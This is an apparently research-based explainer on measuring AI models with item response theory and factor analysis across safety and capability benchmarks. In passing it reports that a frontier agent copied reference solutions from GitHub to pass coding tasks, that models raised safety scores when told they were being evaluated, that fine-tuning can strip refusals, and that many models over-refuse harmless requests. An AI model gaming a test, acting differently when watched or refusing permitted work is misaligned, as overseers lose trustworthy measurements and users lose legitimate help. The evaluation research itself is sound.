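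Good fit alone is weak evidence for a structure. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 open models. The most flexible structure fit best by RMSEA (0.04), but it predicted held-out answers with an AUC of only 0.77, while a simpler one reached 0.95. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Flexible structures could fit well even after the team randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks.

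Multidimensional IRT works with the individual answers and gives each AI model several abilities. With two, the formula is:

p = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

Here a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each ability. Suppose both are 1 and b is 1. A model with abilities of 2 and 0 then has a 73% chance of success, and so does a model with abilities of 1 and 1, because strength in one area makes up for weakness in the other. Analysts fit versions with one, two or more abilities and check which best predicts the answers of models left out of the fitting.

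### What eight safety benchmarks measure

A single score summarizes results on safety benchmarks poorly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, uses answers from up to 192 chat models to 5,255 questions in eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards them for answering harmless requests that look suspicious. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and Health-ORSC tests how models handle potential harm in a health context.

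The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance, with an RMSEA of 0.32, more than five times the usual limit. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

The largest factor, labeled refusal strictness, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third set of harmful requests at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89 with each other but at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones. Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to the second factor, truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01), but correlates at 0.65 with the third, contextual harm.

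The benchmarks' labels were a poor guide to these groups. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are both sets of harmful requests, but AdvBench was grouped with the health benchmark and Do-Not-Answer with TruthfulQA. The researchers point out that the factor names, too, only summarize which benchmarks move together.

It is clearer that one factor is too few than exactly how many are needed. A different version of parallel analysis kept two, and the RMSEA never reached the level of a close fit. When the researchers fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the answers, adding a second ability greatly improved the predictions for left-out models. A third improved them further by about half as much, and a fourth only slightly. Two abilities scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. An overseer can be confident that these benchmarks measure at least two things.

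### How refusing more raises the average

A hypothetical model refuses 70% of the harmful requests in each of the five refusal benchmarks, answers 80% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, and scores 60% on each of the other two benchmarks, for an average of 69%. An update then makes it refuse more requests of both kinds, so that it refuses 90% of harmful requests but answers only 30% of harmless ones.

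| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five refusal benchmarks | 70% | 90% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 80% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA and Health-ORSC | 60% | 60% |
| Average of all eight | 69% | 75% |

The average rises by six points although the model has become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It rises because five benchmarks count refusal as correct and only one counts it as an error. If the overseer gave the two kinds of request equal weight and left out the other benchmarks, the score would fall from 75% to 60%. The choice of weights is therefore a judgment about how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with a harmful answer, and someone should make it openly.

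Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard raised the average correlation among three refusal benchmarks in the study from −0.18 to 0.78, and short tests then reproduced the combined score much better. But the combined score then measures how strict a model is, and a stricter model isn't always safer or better. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem.

### The evidence for one general capability

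Capability benchmarks look different, because models that are strong in one subject are usually strong in others. Truong and colleagues gave each of their 172 models a single ability across 22 datasets and predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.83. Using a separate ability for each dataset raised this only to 0.87. But much of the predictive power came from the estimates of question difficulty, and a response model can achieve a high AUC even if its ability estimates are crude. The small gain is therefore weaker evidence for using a single ability than it seems.

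Factor analyses give more direct evidence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined ten common benchmarks, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined twelve, including four that imitate paid work. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. The broadest collection of tasks is WILD, from Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues' *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). It is built from 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks.

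| Study | Models in the analysis | Share of variance for the first factor | Factors kept by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 47% | 3 or 2, depending on the version |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | almost 70% | up to 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 72% of the variance the tests share | 5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 75% | 1 |
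| Zhu | 96 | 79% | 1 |

The methods differ, so the shares are not strictly comparable, but the first factor is large in every capability study. Researchers disagree about what it represents. Kearns found that model size (the number of parameters) accounted for 47% of the variation in the factor, and concluded that the factor is a stand-in for size rather than a real ability. Zhu studied frontier models, whose sizes are mostly secret, and found that release date accounted for about half of the variation.

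Kearns concludes more than the correlation supports. Larger models may do better at everything because size increases a general ability, and Hardy and colleagues found a stable general factor that rose with size. But the correlation should still concern anyone who oversees altered models. A fine-tuned model has the same number of parameters as its parent, so a factor that mostly separates small, old models from large, new ones may be a poor measure of what fine-tuning changed.

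Hardy and colleagues' data, which include many derivatives, suggest that such changes are uneven. Among models of similar size, those with a chat template, a sign of training to follow instructions, were much stronger in the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark but tended to be weaker in the ability specific to a benchmark of informal reasoning. The data are observational, so other differences between the models could contribute. The choice of scale also greatly affected the top of the leaderboard, where only one model from the top 1% by average score stayed in the top 1% when the team ranked models by the general factor.

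Krumdick and colleagues tested whether estimating several abilities instead of one helps to predict results on new tasks. They fitted their response models to 55 AI models, then used a few answers from each of the other ten to predict its scores on tasks it had not yet attempted. They repeated this with 20 random splits. A version with one general ability and several narrower ones predicted scores to within 7 percentage points on average after 16 well-chosen questions, and to within 6 after 128.

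With fixed tests of up to 32 questions, estimating a single ability worked about as well as estimating several. By 128 questions, the version with several abilities had the smaller error on every task. The main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but a small check with one such model showed no clear loss of accuracy. The analysis also used mostly short tasks, so its results may not apply to long agent tasks.

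Zhu also found that a dominant factor can leave out useful information. When he predicted each work-related benchmark from the other eleven, the plain average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The three factors had no advantage with another family of prediction methods, but those methods fitted the data worse. One ability is a reasonable summary of an ordinary model if an overseer has time for only a few dozen questions, but several abilities give a better summary if there is time for more.

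### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Estimating several abilities will not help if the questions measure the wrong kind of thing. They might measure capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, or propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. They might also measure the strength of its safeguards, which is how much effort someone needs to get harmful help from it despite its refusals and any filters.

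| Quantity | How to test it | Decisions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Good tools, several attempts, refusals removed | Designation, release of weights, whether a model needs safeguards |
| Propensity | Realistic situations in which the model is free to behave well or badly | Release of a hosted model, corrective measures |
| Strength of safeguards | Attackers with a stated budget of time and attempts | Release of a hosted model, restricted access, whether the safeguards suffice |

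A change in any of the three can justify a retest, and each can change without the others. In compression tests by Twagirayezu and Mitra, one model kept almost all of its accuracy but refused fewer harmful requests. Someone can also cause this deliberately by fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, while its knowledge stays the same. A capability test would then show no change, even though the model had become far more dangerous to release to the public.

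Refusals can also distort a capability test. A model with a biology ability of 1 should get 73% of questions of difficulty 0 right. If it refuses 30% of them and the scorer counts refusals as wrong answers, it gets 51% and an estimated ability of about 0.05. A fine-tune that removes the refusals would then seem to add almost a full logit of ability, even if the model learned no biology. Evaluators should record refusals separately and test a version that does not refuse if the developer can supply one.

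The eight safety benchmarks mainly measure propensity, since each model answered each fixed request once. A test of safeguards has to measure how much effort an attacker needs to get an answer, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. If a model refuses 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, so a high refusal rate does not prove that the safeguards are strong.

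For open-weight models, the decision to release depends mostly on capability, because anyone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without filters.

### Whether a score predicts anything outside the test

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) explains the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict definition, which requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. On this view, a test could predict outcomes well and still be invalid, for instance if "reasoning" scores only reflected model size. The older, looser view judges validity by accumulated evidence. Scores should agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and differ from those from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

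An overseer more urgently needs predictive validity, which means that higher scores go with more harm, or more useful work, outside the test. Krumdick and colleagues use the term for predicting scores on other benchmarks, which is a weaker standard because benchmarks can predict one another very well and all fail to measure what matters in practice.

A convincing study would give several models with well-separated abilities to different groups of people working on a realistic task, while another group worked without AI. If success rose with the models' estimated ability, that would be some evidence that the scale predicts real assistance. For dangerous subjects, researchers could use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Records of actual misuse would help too, but popular models will appear in more incidents because more people use them, and good safeguards will reduce incidents even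 when a model is highly capable.

Benchmark papers seldom offer evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The existing evidence can be discouraging, as in experiments cited in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), where high scores on medical exam questions did not predict performance on real clinical records. Safety scores are no better supported, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns against basing consequential claims on them without such evidence.

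An ability estimate for hacking is good evidence that a model can solve problems like those in the test, but weaker evidence of how much the model would help a real attacker. Fine-tuning can weaken that evidence further, because a model fine-tuned on similar problems may improve only on the test.

### Domain scales or a single index

The main argument for separate domain scales is that decisions can depend on ability in a particular domain. The US executive order concerns cyber ability, and a model's skill at history is irrelevant to it. An average across domains can also hide the change an overseer is looking for. If an update raises a model's hacking ability by 1.5 logits and lowers its ability in five other domains by 0.3 each, the average stays the same.

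A single index is more precise than separate estimates for each domain. One hundred questions, each with an even chance of success, give a standard error of 0.2 logits, but dividing them among five domains raises the standard error of each estimate to about 0.45. An index also suits the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, which is not limited to one subject. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single capability score predicts benchmark results well, but notes that it cannot describe a model fully. The paper cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, nicknamed "Claudiness" because this profile is common among Anthropic's Claude models.

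A scale can also be too narrow, with too few questions to measure the ability reliably. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities and tested 41 models. Only 19 abilities had more than ten questions in each of three benchmarks, and the estimates for 14 of those agreed at least moderately across benchmarks. The weakest results came from abilities with fewer than ten questions. Narrow scales can help a developer decide what to train next, but a threshold needs a scale based on enough questions.

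Multidimensional IRT is a compromise that can use answers in one domain to sharpen the estimate in another. This works well for models with typical profiles but can fail for altered ones. Suppose programming and biology abilities both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8. A derivative has average programming ability, 0, but its answers to 20 biology questions put its biology ability at 2. Using the correlation would lower the biology estimate to about 1.3, since part of the high result would be put down to luck. If the threshold were 1.5, the derivative would pass with an estimate below it because most other models with its programming ability are weaker in biology.

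An overseer can use a general index to track the frontier and choose which models to examine more closely. When a decision concerns a particular danger, the estimate should come from enough questions in that domain to be reliable without results from other domains. This matters most when someone may have fine-tuned the model for that danger.

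## Building and calibrating the question bank

Once evaluators have chosen a domain, they need a question bank, a set of questions with known difficulties on a common scale. Any mistake in calibrating the bank affects every ability estimate they make with it.

Truong and colleagues calibrated 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, using answers from 172 models. The answers came from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public collection of benchmark results, and the questions covered subjects from school mathematics to detecting toxic comments.

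### Collecting the answers

Calibration starts from a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs these individual results as well as averages, which is one reason *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results question by question. An overseer who keeps the question bank secret could still publish the matrix without the text of the questions.

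The matrix usually has gaps. In Truong and colleagues' data, the number of models per dataset ranged from 32 to 135, so at most 43% of the cells hold an answer. IRT can use incomplete rows. The response model can allow for gaps left when evaluators skip the hard datasets for models that did badly on easy ones, but not for gaps left when developers submit only the runs that went well.

Truong and colleagues removed duplicate questions, questions answered by fewer than 30 models, and models with fewer than 30 answers. They also removed questions that every model got right or every model got wrong. If every model passes a question, lowering its estimated difficulty always improves the formula's fit, so there is no finite estimate.

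Overseers should keep questions that no model has solved in reserve. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed 166 runs on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found 27 that no run had solved. Evaluators will need tasks like these for stronger models and can calibrate them as soon as some models solve them.

Differences in estimated ability are harder to trust when almost every model passes the questions. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on one set of harmful requests, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The paper presents this spread as extra resolution among the safest models, but only a few failures separate them, so nobody should rely on these gaps without seeing their standard errors.

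The matrix can also contain errors. Bulut compared its scores with the reported scores for 41 runs and found two broken files. One marked every task as unsolved for a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported solve rate of 69.6%. Keeping that file would have made the tasks look harder than they are.

### Fitting the difficulties

Evaluators start without knowing the models' abilities or the questions' difficulties, although either would be easy to estimate from the other. The usual solution is marginal maximum likelihood estimation, which software often carries out with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts from rough estimates of the difficulties and repeats two steps.

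The expectation step calculates the probability of each possible ability for each model, given the model's answers and the current difficulty estimates. It initially assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As a simplified example, assume instead that the only possible abilities are −1 and 1, and that they are equally likely beforehand. A model answers two questions of difficulty 0 correctly and a third incorrectly. The probability of this pattern is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.144 if the model's ability is 1, and 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.053 if it is −1. The probability that its ability is 1 therefore rises from 50% to 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.053) = 73%. Real software does the same calculation over a finer grid of abilities.

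Adding up these probabilities over all models gives the expected number of models at each ability. Say there are 100 models, with 60 expected at 1 and 40 at −1. Under the Rasch model, the maximization step then gives each question the difficulty at which the formula predicts as many right answers as the models actually gave. If 50 models got a question right, its difficulty b has to satisfy

60σ(1 − b) + 40σ(−1 − b) = 50,

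which gives b ≈ 0.23. The new difficulties change the probabilities in the next expectation step, and the algorithm stops when the difficulties settle. The method is "marginal" because it averages over the possible abilities of each model instead of committing to one. Afterwards, evaluators hold the difficulties fixed and find the most likely ability of each model.

The number of models limits how precisely a question's difficulty can be estimated. If 30 models each have a 50% chance of answering correctly, the standard error of the difficulty is 1/√(30 × 0.25), or about 0.37 logits. With 135 such models, it is 0.17. For a hard question that 30 models each have a 10% chance of answering correctly, it is 0.61. Adding questions hardly helps. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), more questions improved the ability estimates,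 but only more models clearly improved the estimates for the questions.

Much of this error cancels out across the questions in a test. If the errors are independent, being off by about 0.37 on the difficulty of each of 100 questions shifts the ability estimate by only about 0.04. But the errors do not cancel if evaluators choose questions because of their estimates. For instance, choosing the questions that seem to discriminate best favors those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

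### Checking the fit on answers the software has not seen

A response model with enough parameters can fit its own data well and still predict new answers badly. Truong and colleagues therefore hid 20% of the answers during fitting. The AUC was 0.83 on the hidden answers and 0.85 on the rest, so there was little overfitting.

The AUC measures only whether predictions are in the right order. If a model has a 90% chance of answering one question correctly and a 40% chance of answering another correctly, predictions of 60% and 10% rank the two questions correctly, but both are 30 points too low. Setting a threshold requires accurate probabilities.

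Truong and colleagues checked this directly in an earlier version of the analysis, on their project page. They divided the models into six groups by ability and compared the predicted and actual shares of right answers in each group. They reported a fit of 74% and concluded that the Rasch model fits well, but by their definition this means an average gap of 26 percentage points. Some of that gap is due to chance, since in a group of seven models that each have an even chance of answering correctly, the actual share misses the prediction by about 16 points on average. Evaluators should work out how much of the gap chance would produce before they accept or reject the fit.

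Log-loss is a better single measure than the AUC because it penalizes confident wrong predictions. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used it on 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench questions. They repeated the split into fitted and hidden answers five times and started each fit from twenty random points, because the software can settle on a poor solution. A two-parameter model with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.470, which corresponds to a typical probability of 63% for the observed answer. With separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, the log-loss fell to 0.258, or 77%.

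The number of abilities explains only part of that improvement. A formula with a single ability and a floor for lucky successes reached 0.322, or 72%. An overseer who sees a bad fit should therefore try a different curve shape as well as more abilities.

### What the comparison with average scores proves

For their main result, Truong and colleagues compared IRT with the average score. They picked a model at random, scored it on 50 questions, and used each method to predict its answers to 50 others. IRT reached an average AUC of 0.78, while the average score reached 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

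The 0.50 follows almost entirely from the design of the comparison. If a model got 60% of the first set right, the average score predicts a 60% chance of success on every question in the second set, so it cannot rank those questions. This would be true even if the average matched the model's score on the second set exactly.

The 0.78 shows that difficulties estimated from other models carry over to a new one. But it is weak evidence about the ability estimate, because for a single model, changing θ moves all the predicted chances in the same direction and leaves their order unchanged. A fairer comparison would have been with each question's pass rate among the other models, which can also rank questions.

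Another of their experiments is closer to what overseers need, because it directly tests whether a change of questions misleads the evaluator. They left one model out of the calibration and scored it on 50 easy and 50 hard sets of 100 questions each. In the three datasets they show, the average scores formed two separate clusters, and neither contained the score on the full dataset. The range of IRT estimates did include the full-dataset ability, though this criterion is lenient because widely scattered estimates would also meet it.

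### Predicting difficulty from the text of a question

Calibrating 1,000 new questions on 40 models requires collecting and scoring 40,000 answers. Evaluators have to replace leaked questions, so this work recurs. Truong and colleagues address this with amortized calibration, which predicts a question's difficulty from its text.

The language model Llama-3-8B first turns each question, along with a short description of its dataset, into 4,096 numbers that represent its content. A linear formula then converts these numbers into a difficulty. Evaluators can fit the formula to difficulties they have already calibrated, or fit it directly to the models' answers while estimating the models' abilities. On questions left out of the fitting, the predicted difficulties gave about the same AUC and similar ability estimates as traditional calibration. Replacing Llama with a Mistral model changed the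 results little.

These results are averages over many questions, and the prediction for any one question can be far off. Such errors may be tolerable in a long test. If predictions miss by 1 logit and the errors are independent, the ability estimate from 100 questions will be off by only about 0.1 logit. But if the formula underestimates the difficulty of every question in an unfamiliar subject by 1 logit, each model tested on that subject will seem 1 logit weaker than it is.

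The second case is a danger for a bank on hacking or biological weapons, whose questions may resemble nothing in the 22 datasets. The predicted difficulty also stays the same when a question leaks. Overseers can use predictions to decide which new questions are worth testing, but should replace them with estimates from real answers before a decision depends on them.

### Generating questions of a chosen difficulty

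A bank may lack questions at the difficulty an evaluator needs. Truong and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write such questions. They fine-tuned it on existing questions labeled with their predicted difficulties, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for writing questions close to a requested difficulty. For each request, the model wrote 64 candidates, and their program kept the one closest to the requested difficulty.

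The average error was 0.12 logits for training data and 0.15 for test data, about a tenth of the error from fine-tuning alone. However, these figures measure the gap between the requested difficulty and the difficulty predicted by the paper's own formula, not how difficult the questions actually are for models. Picking the best of 64 candidates can make the formula's predictions less accurate for the selected questions, because it favors questions that the formula misjudges in the desired direction.

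The team did test some generated questions on real models. They gave 35 models two banks of 1,000 questions written in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, along with the original questions. For the eight models left out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with those estimated from the originals. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96, so the result is encouraging but far from proof that generated and original questions are interchangeable.

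Truong and colleagues consider expert review essential, mainly to catch bias, and report that the generators often failed to stop properly or keep to the format. One of their example questions, on how a reaction's rate constant depends on temperature, also supports the case for review, because two of its four answer options are the same correct formula. If the answer key accepts only one of them, a model that knows the chemistry will often lose the point, and an easy question will be calibrated as a hard one.

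### Few models and very many questions

AI benchmarks have far more questions than test takers, the reverse of the human exams for which psychometricians developed these methods. Models also tend to cluster in families, while standard software assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these differences matter by simulating answers from known abilities and question properties. It compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions, using three response models and simulations based on six widely used benchmarks.

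| Tool | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Averages over possible abilities, as above | Can become infeasible on large benchmarks |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws thousands of plausible sets of values, which also show the uncertainty | Can become infeasible on large benchmarks |
| Variational inference | Approximates the uncertainty with a simple distribution that is quick to fit | Can give unreliable question properties and rankings when models are few or their abilities not normally distributed |
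| Neural pseudo-Siamese estimator | Trains one network for abilities and another for question properties | Same as variational inference |

The tools that can handle a very large benchmark can go wrong when the panel of models is small. An overseer with a small panel would therefore do better to cut the question bank to a size that the classical tools can manage.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the neural tool and used it to estimate four properties for each of 41,871 questions from the answers of 12 models. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so on average at least ten questions shared each pattern, and the answers give no basis for distinguishing between questions with the same pattern. The tool predicted hidden answers better than older methods, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.70 for maximum likelihood, but good predictions do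 not guarantee correct question properties. The paper also reports that the properties stayed similar when the tool was refitted on random subsets of the questions. Every refit used the same 12 models, however, so this does not show whether 12 models are enough to estimate the properties correctly.

Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found that estimates of question properties were poor with 30 test takers. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) says that even 100 people are typically too few in human testing, and *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a minimum of about 200 for a stable two-parameter fit. Truong and colleagues had 172 models in total, but no more than 135 for any single dataset. A panel of related models also contains less information than its size suggests, because models derived from the same parent tend to fail the same questions.

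Bulut reports that no minimum suits every bank, so Jiang and colleagues recommend a simulation based on one's own fit. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes the procedure. Evaluators treat the fitted values as true, generate artificial responses from them, fit those responses with the same software and compare the results with the original values. If the software cannot recover the difficulties used to generate the data, its difficulty estimates from the real responses are probably inaccurate too.

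Bulut followed this advice with simulated leaderboards of roughly 30 to 50 runs and a Rasch-type model. The estimated difficulties correlated with the true ones at 0.96, which corresponds to errors of about 0.4 logits. Difficulty estimates can therefore be accurate with few test takers if the response model is simple and correct. The simulation assumed that the response model was correct, so evaluators still need to check how well it fits real answers.

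### What priors can repair

Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. Suppose the ten strongest models in a panel of twenty pass a question and the ten weakest fail it. A steeper curve always fits these results better, so the estimate of discrimination grows without limit. With few models, some questions will split the panel this neatly by chance.

Regularization adds a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the answers, so that an extreme discrimination estimate needs strong evidence. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used a log-normal prior for discrimination and a normal prior for the intercept, which determines the difficulty. To test these priors, the researchers randomly split their models into two halves, found the 25 questions that discriminated most in one half, and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other.

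| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Discrimination retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Priors thus correct most of the overestimate in discrimination, but not all of it. When the questions are close to the model's ability, the standard error of an ability estimate is inversely proportional to discrimination. If true discrimination is only 68% to 76% of the fitted value, the true standard error is about 1.3 to 1.5 times the reported one. Without priors, it would be about 2.6 to 3.6 times the reported one. The gap should be smaller when evaluators calibrate on all of their models instead of half.

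Regularization can also fail when the panel is very small. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* describes an attempt to fit a two-parameter model to 15 AI models with a penalty on unusual discriminations. The discriminations stayed reasonable, but the abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and the fit did not converge, whereas the Rasch model worked on the same data.

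A log-normal prior on discrimination allows only positive values, so a faulty question with negative discrimination will appear to discriminate only weakly. Evaluators should look for such questions before they fit the model.

### When the Rasch model is the safer choice

With fewer than about 100 reasonably varied models, the Rasch model is usually the safer choice because it needs only one parameter per question. Truong and colleagues chose it because extra parameters, including a floor for guessing, had not improved their predictions. The Rasch model is also easier to defend in a dispute, since a provider can check that two models with the same number of right answers on the same test received the same ability estimate.

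Using the Rasch model can make little difference to ability estimates even when it fits worse. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that the abilities from the Rasch model and a two-parameter model correlated at 0.995, although the two-parameter model fitted clearly better. But all the runs had attempted the same tasks, and the choice of model matters more when the questions change. Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1 and the questions have a difficulty of 0. If their discrimination is 2, it gets 88% of them right, and the Rasch formula returns an ability of 2. If their discrimination is 0.5, it gets 62% right, and the formula returns 0.5. An overseer who switched from the first set to the second would see a false drop of 1.5 logits.

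The Rasch model is therefore safe for comparisons over time only if each test contains a similar mix of high- and low-discrimination questions. Rough estimates of discrimination are good enough to balance the mix. With 150 or more varied AI models, a two-parameter model with priors is a reasonable alternative if it passes a split-half test like the one above. If the two response models would lead to different decisions, the overseer should collect more answers before deciding.

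### A checklist for accepting a calibration

The limits in this table are reasonable starting points and not an established standard.

| Check | Accept the calibration if |
|---|---|
| Response matrix | Scores computed from it match the reported scores to within one percentage point |
| Panel of models | It includes several families, some derivatives, and models on both sides of any planned threshold |
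| Answers per question | At least 30 models answered each question, with both successes and failures |
| Stability of the fit | Different starting points lead to nearly the same difficulties |
| Hidden answers | Log-loss is lower than for predictions from pass rates alone, and gaps between predicted and actual success are no larger than chance would produce |
| Simulated recovery | The same software recovers known difficulties to within the error that the decision allows |
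| Split-half test | Questions chosen for high discrimination keep most of it on models left out of the choice |
| Choice of response model | The Rasch and two-parameter models lead to the same decision |
| Predicted difficulties | Evaluators have marked them as provisional and checked a sample against real answers |
| Generated questions | An expert has read each one and confirmed that it has exactly one correct answer or a clear scoring rule |

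## Testing a model: fixed conditions, few questions and a stated error

With a calibrated question bank, an evaluator can place a new model on the scale using a few dozen to a few hundred questions. The estimate applies to the model only under the test conditions, because a different scaffold, a longer time limit or a reworded prompt can change it even when the weights stay the same. Evaluators therefore need to choose these conditions before the test and keep them the same in later rounds.

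### Test conditions

Truong and colleagues point out that a model's answers also depend on the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), the worked examples in the prompt, and whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The Rasch model has no term for any of these, so their effects end up in the ability estimate.

| Condition | What to fix and record |
|---|---|
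| Scaffold | Name, version, tools and limits on single commands |
| Effort and budget | Reasoning setting, tokens, time and number of attempts |
| Prompt | Standing instructions, wording, examples and temperature |
| Compression | Number of bits per parameter |
| Network access | Which addresses the model can reach |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters are on or off |

The number of attempts can matter more than anything else in the table. A model with an even chance of solving a task has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. If the evaluator treated that 97% as the chance of success in a single attempt, the model would seem 3.4 logits more able than it is.

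Time limits can have a smaller effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gave each agent 50 minutes per task and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks but still passed 65 of them, so more time could have raised its score by at most two percentage points. In a separate comparison of three open-weight models, the typical failed run used 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one, so a token limit would mostly cut off runs that would have failed anyway. This may not hold for harder tasks.

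Wording is harder to control because no single wording is the correct one. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, compared scores on the original questions with average scores over many rewordings. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks, and in 38 of the 56 combinations the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 percentage points. The same wording could raise one model's score and lower another's. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the largest difference was 8 points. Using several wordings in a test makes the estimate depend less on any one of them.

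Agents with network access can look up the answers. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, its developers found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The new version lets the agent connect only to the address that serves the model.

Evaluators should also test a model at the precision its users get, since Gao and colleagues found that endpoints serving the same weights differed by several points. For a hosted model, they may need two estimates, one with safeguards off to measure capability and one with the public safeguards on. Mixing the two can cause large errors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that telling models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible typically raised their estimated ability on HarmBench, where refusing counts as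 correct, by 1.69 logits.

### How much of an agent's ability belongs to the scaffold

In a November 2026 study, Bulut split a coding agent's ability into three parts: one for the model, one for the scaffold, and one for the pairing of the two. The third part allows for scaffolds that suit some models better than others. It also absorbs differences that the labels don't show, such as a newer version of the scaffold. He then estimated how much each part contributes to the variance in ability between runs.

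| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| The 35 of those runs in which models and scaffolds overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a strong model always runs in the same scaffold, its effect on the results can't be separated from the scaffold's. The second row avoids this problem but covers only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the scaffold's share could be from 2% to 39%. The Terminal-Bench data have much more overlap between models and scaffolds, which narrows the range to 4% to 14%.

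In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the scaffold explained about 9% of the variance due to the model, the scaffold and their pairing, which is close to Bulut's results. Its share of all variance in success was only 0.3%, because that total also includes differences between tasks and between runs.

A factor that explains only a small share of the variance can still have a large effect on one model's score, because the models on these leaderboards range from very weak to very strong. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models listed on SWE-bench Verified with at least two scaffolds typically scored 15.6 percentage points higher with their best scaffold than with their worst. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, ranged from 34% to 63%, a difference of 1.2 logits if all tasks were equally hard. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the leaderboard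 were all within 8.8 points of one another.

Not all of that gap comes from the choice of scaffold. Five model-scaffold pairs had more than one submission, and scores for the same pair typically differed by 5.4 points and in one case by 23. Teams may have improved their scaffolds between submissions without changing the name. The data are also observational, since teams choose models and scaffolds together and tune one to the other.

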